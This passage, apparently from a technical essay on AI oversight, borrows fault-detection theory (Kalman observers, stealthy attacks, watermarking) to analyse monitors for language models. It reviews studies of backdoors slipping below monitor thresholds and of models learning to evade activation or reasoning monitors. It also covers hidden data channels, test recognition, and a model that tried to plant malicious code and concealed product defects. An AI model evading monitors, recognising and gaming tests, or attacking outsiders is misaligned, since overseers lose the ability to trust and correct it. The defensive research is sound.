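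Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't defeat the method this way without sacrificing the backdoor. The result with the strongest penalty supports this, since the group dropped to rank 86 but the backdoor rarely worked. The result with the mild penalty is harder to reconcile with their conclusion, because the group's z-score fell just below 1.645, the paper's threshold for the top 5%, while the backdoor still fired almost half the time. An auditor who read only the ten highest-scoring groups would have missed this one.

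A backdoor that fires 48% of the time may be enough for an attacker. If attempts are independent, five of them give a 96% chance of at least one success, and even at a 13% rate, twenty attempts give a 94% chance. Hiding the backdoor therefore made it less reliable but did not destroy it.

Other features of the test make it hard to draw a firm conclusion either way. The medium penalty gave a higher z-score than the mild one, so some of the variation is probably noise. The scores also come from ordinary questions about the books, so a live monitor might still have flagged the real trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only this backdoor and describe the analysis as preliminary.

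### Keeping the monitor out of training

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning can teach models to evade activation monitors. However, none of the eight models tested in the paper learned to lower a monitor's score just by seeing that score during a conversation.

The most direct precaution is to leave the residual out of the training objective. Training that rewards small residuals may remove the fault, or only the part of it that the monitor can detect, and the residual looks the same in both cases.

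A developer can also train against a monitor by accident. Suppose a training recipe keeps producing the same hidden fault, and each new version has a 5% chance of passing the monitor anyway. If the developer retrains up to 20 times and releases the first version that passes, it has a 64% chance of releasing a faulty one. Holding back one reference model until the release decision would avoid some of this risk, just as researchers hold back a test set. But if the developer goes back to retraining each time the model fails the final check, that reference gradually loses its value too.

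Telling a model about a monitor can change its behavior even without training on the monitor's scores. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) examines a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects. Further documents described a monitor that would read the model's written reasoning, and warned of a shutdown if the reasoning revealed concealment. The model then denied the defect in 56% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught only 40% of those denials.

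Additional training to make the reasoning easier to monitor reduced the denials to 25% and raised the share caught to 93%, so adaptation can be reversed in at least some cases. But this monitor read text, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would restore a residual based on activations.

### Secret and random checks

Rinberg and colleagues require the verifier to choose secretly and at random which answers to replay, because an attacker who could predict the choice could avoid detection by altering only the others. If the verifier replays a random 1% of answers and the attacker alters 300, the verifier has a 95% chance of replaying at least one altered answer.

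Keeping the seed secret also lowers the cap on hidden information. If the recipient of the hidden data doesn't know the seed and the compromised server has limited time to search for useful answers, the attacker can use only the positions where the verifier would accept more than one token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions qualify, with two acceptable tokens each. This makes the cap about 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token answer. They call this a simplified model because an attacker might find prompts with more such positions.

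An operator could also randomize the reference. If a model has adapted to one of three references and the monitor picks one at random for each episode, the model will face a reference it hasn't adapted to in two thirds of episodes. This helps less if the references have similar blind spots, and the studies of correlated errors suggest they often do. Secrecy can also become less effective over time, because someone who sees which actions the monitor blocks can gradually work out what triggers it. An operator may therefore not want to explain every alarm to the user who caused it.

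The limit that Bai and colleagues describe also applies to secret detectors. If the outputs barely diverge, a secret detector can't separate them any better than a public one. Secrecy can only make it harder for the model or an attacker to make the outputs that similar.

### Designing for the least detectable attack

An observer that detects ordinary faults well may be poor at detecting an attack designed to evade it. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence in noisy linear systems*, consider an attacker who adds a constant offset to some of a plant's sensors. For each possible gain, they find the offset that is hardest to detect among those that do a given amount of harm. They then look for the gain that makes this worst-case offset easiest to detect.

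They proved that the Kalman gain is the best choice at the moment the attack begins, whichever sensors the attacker controls, but a different gain may be better later. The leaking tank shows how large the difference can be. Its Kalman gain is 0.9, because the level sensor is perfect until someone tampers with it. The table gives the KL divergence of a single residual when an attacker makes the sensor read 1 too high and the random inflow has a standard deviation of 1.

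| Gain L | Divergence when the offset first appears | Divergence after the residual settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The Kalman observer is the most sensitive to the attack at first, but the divergence falls a hundredfold after a single step. An attacker who goes undetected at that first step can stay almost hidden afterward. The observer with no correction is less sensitive at the start but keeps its sensitivity, so an engineer who has the resources for both might run them together. For a language model, this would mean using one reference model that reads the transcript and another that writes its own answer.

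Dong and Teixeira's method needs a list of the sensors an attacker can reach and a formula for the harm. Nobody has either for a frontier model, so an operator can't yet use the method to calculate the worst case.

### Testing the system with signals of its own

The monitors described so far wait for a fault to show itself. In active detection, the defender changes the inputs so that an attack has to reveal itself. Weerakkody and colleagues study this with replay attacks, in which someone records a plant's sensor readings during normal operation and plays them back to the monitor while doing something else to the plant. (This has nothing to do with replaying a model's text on a trusted copy.)

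The recorded readings are real, so they look normal. For many plants with ordinary feedback control, Weerakkody and colleagues proved that the average divergence per step falls to zero over time, which leaves the monitor with almost nothing to detect. They defend against this by adding small random changes, called a watermark, to the commands. The plant's real readings reflect those changes, but the recorded ones can't, because the attacker recorded them before the defender chose the changes.

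In the tank, the operator could vary the metered inflow at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. The observer receives each change and predicts its effect on the level, so a recording that doesn't reflect the change leaves a residual. The formula of Weerakkody and colleagues gives a divergence of at least 0.125 nats per step. CUSUM would then detect the recording after about 110 steps or fewer, with one false alarm allowed per million steps.

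The watermark's random commands make the plant run less well. In a vehicle simulation by Weerakkody and colleagues, a watermark raised the value of the controller's cost function by 40%. This increase and the guaranteed divergence are both proportional to the watermark's variance, so doubling the evidence also doubles the increase.

An operator could mix tasks with known correct outcomes into an AI agent's ordinary work at random times. The operator could also vary harmless details of the instructions and check that the agent's behavior changes as the reference model predicts. These probes could reveal a backdoor or hijacking that ordinary traffic never triggers, but only if a probe happens to meet the condition that triggers it.

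A watermark works because the attacker can't predict it or separate it from normal commands. Probes for language models need to be similarly hard to recognize, because a model that recognizes a probe may behave well only while the probe lasts.

### Models that recognize tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute and tried to plant malicious code in a real software project unrelated to the test. The institute's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios that offered similar opportunities. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

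The newer Anthropic models' better behavior may not reflect better intentions. Mythos 5's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models' reasoning did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models behave better in general or only recognize tests better.

Counting written remarks about being tested may also underestimate how often models recognize tests. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task was for, 45% of its answers identified it as an alignment test, though the question may have prompted some of these. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished tests from real use well above chance. It also cites work in which recognizing a test changed models' behavior. The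 size and direction of the change varied between models, and in open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers.

A model that recognizes it is in a simulation doesn't always act cautiously. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, but it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It may have attacked because it believed nobody could be harmed, in which case its behavior in the simulation is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

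A model's own judgment isn't a dependable reference either. Järviniemi and colleagues resumed the original task from an edited summary that contained up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. The more evidence the summary contained, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued the task with all 16 pieces, it attacked in every run. A monitor that used the model's answers to predict its actions would have wrongly predicted that it wouldn't attack.

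### Calibrating on behavior from tests

Test recognition also makes the alarm threshold less reliable. If the calibration runs come from tests, the model may believe it is being tested, which could change how it behaves and computes. Those runs could then differ systematically from later ones, even on identical tasks, whereas the guarantees on false alarms require the two to be similar.

Suppose a monitor's scores are normally distributed, with a threshold that flags 1% of fault-free test runs and catches 95% of faults. If fault-free runs score one standard deviation higher in real use than in tests, the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%. If all runs score one standard deviation lower, false alarms almost disappear, but the monitor catches only 74% of faults. The second case is more dangerous because an operator who sees few alarms has no obvious reason to recalibrate.

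The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that models' awareness of being tested has already confounded some evaluations. It cites Apollo Research, a testing company that found so much of this awareness in Claude 4.6 that the company didn't consider its results reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

More realistic tests would reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) describes a test environment whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. A later model might notice details that those models missed.

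The operator can also calibrate on logs of real use, which are representative by definition, but then doesn't know which runs are normal, and a few bad runs can push a strict threshold too high. With tests, the operator knows what each run should contain but not whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

An operator with data from both tests and real use can at least compare them. If the same tasks produce clearly different residuals in the two settings, the test-based threshold is unsafe to rely on. If the residuals match, the model could still differ between the settings in ways the monitor doesn't measure.
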